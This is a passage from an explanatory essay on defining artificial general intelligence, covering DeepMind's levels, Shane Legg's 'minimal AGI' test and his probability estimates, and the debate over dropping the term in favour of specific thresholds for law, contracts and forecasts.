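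One scheme, in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since updated), does mention o3. It lists o3, when given tools and supporting software, as a possible example of general-purpose AI that performs most tasks at expert level, at least for mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. In DeepMind's terms, o3 would then have high performance in those fields but not generality. A scale with only "narrow" and "general" fits reasoning models poorly, because they are far broader than a chess program but still have large gaps. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism and proposed five degrees of generality instead.

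Burnell and colleagues, who include Morris and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, wrote in March 2026 that existing benchmarks were still not good enough to measure a system's full range of abilities. Their finished example profiles describe hypothetical systems. They also changed the reference group to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, which makes some levels much easier to reach, especially for skills such as programming that most adults don't have.

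### Legg's estimate for "minimal AGI"

Legg calls a system "minimal AGI" if it can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and "full AGI" if it covers the whole human range, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50% in an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. On November 25, 2026, he put the chance before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional figure of 65%, according to the news site Digg.

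Legg's 65% estimate was for the future arrival of minimal AGI, so it implies that o1, o3 and GPT-5 had not reached even that level, and neither had the much stronger models of late 2026. He had already told the *Financial Times* in September that it was premature to declare that AGI had arrived, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). An essay launching the institute, which Legg co-directs, gives as a reason that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, though it predicts that those gaps will close soon.

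In Legg's proposed test, a system first has to pass a suite of typical human tasks. Teams of people then spend months looking for weaknesses, with access to every detail of the system, and it qualifies if they find none. The released version of o3 would have failed within minutes. The test is close to Chollet's standard and just as strict, but it is easier to apply because it specifies roughly how long to look and under what conditions.

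### Whether to drop the word

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls "AGI" not very useful because capabilities arrive at different times and there is no clear finish line. It recommends watching for sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A system could threaten national security even if its inability to fold clothes kept it from counting as AGI.

Milan reached a similar conclusion shortly after Cowen's verdict on o3, complaining that people call the term ill-defined and then go on discussing when AGI will arrive. In the correspondence that Milan published, Andrew Conner compared AI to machinery. Machines dig far better than people, wash dishes about as well and still struggle to sew clothes, so it makes little sense to ask when they overtook people at mechanical work. Altman had said something similar in 2024. He no longer thought of AGI as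 a moment in time, and expected that he and his interviewer would not agree even on the year, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

One good reply is that some decisions need a yes or a no. Chalmers notes that a dispute about a word can have serious consequences when the word appears in a law or a contract, because someone has to decide whether a person broke the law or fulfilled the contract. Similarly, Aguilera Briones says that nobody can apply a regulation or a contractual right that depends on AGI until someone has settled what AGI means.

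The other concerns forecasts. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys that give a median date of 2047 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but put even odds of full automation of labor at 2116. The two descriptions sound similar, but the dates are 69 years apart, and a forecast of "AGI" with no definition could mean either. Some forecasters state a threshold, as in *Define AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work*, a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. Even there, a reader who wanted to bet on related predictions first asked for a definition of "knowledge work" and a rule for counting new jobs.

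These replies show that law, contracts and forecasts need a threshold, but not that it has to be called AGI. A forecaster can ask directly about AI doing 90% of knowledge work, and a regulator worried about cyberattacks can test whether a model can carry them out. The narrower terms need to be defined just as carefully, because "expert-level virology" also leaves open which experts, which tasks, how reliably and with what tools. Someone still has to make these choices, but they are easier to see and test without the term "AGI".

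Dropping the word is harder in agreements that already use it. There, who applies the definition matters as well as what it says, and Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote it, who certifies that a system meets it and who may revise it. OpenAI's 2024 agreement with Microsoft, for example, left the decision to OpenAI's board, though it affected Microsoft's rights.
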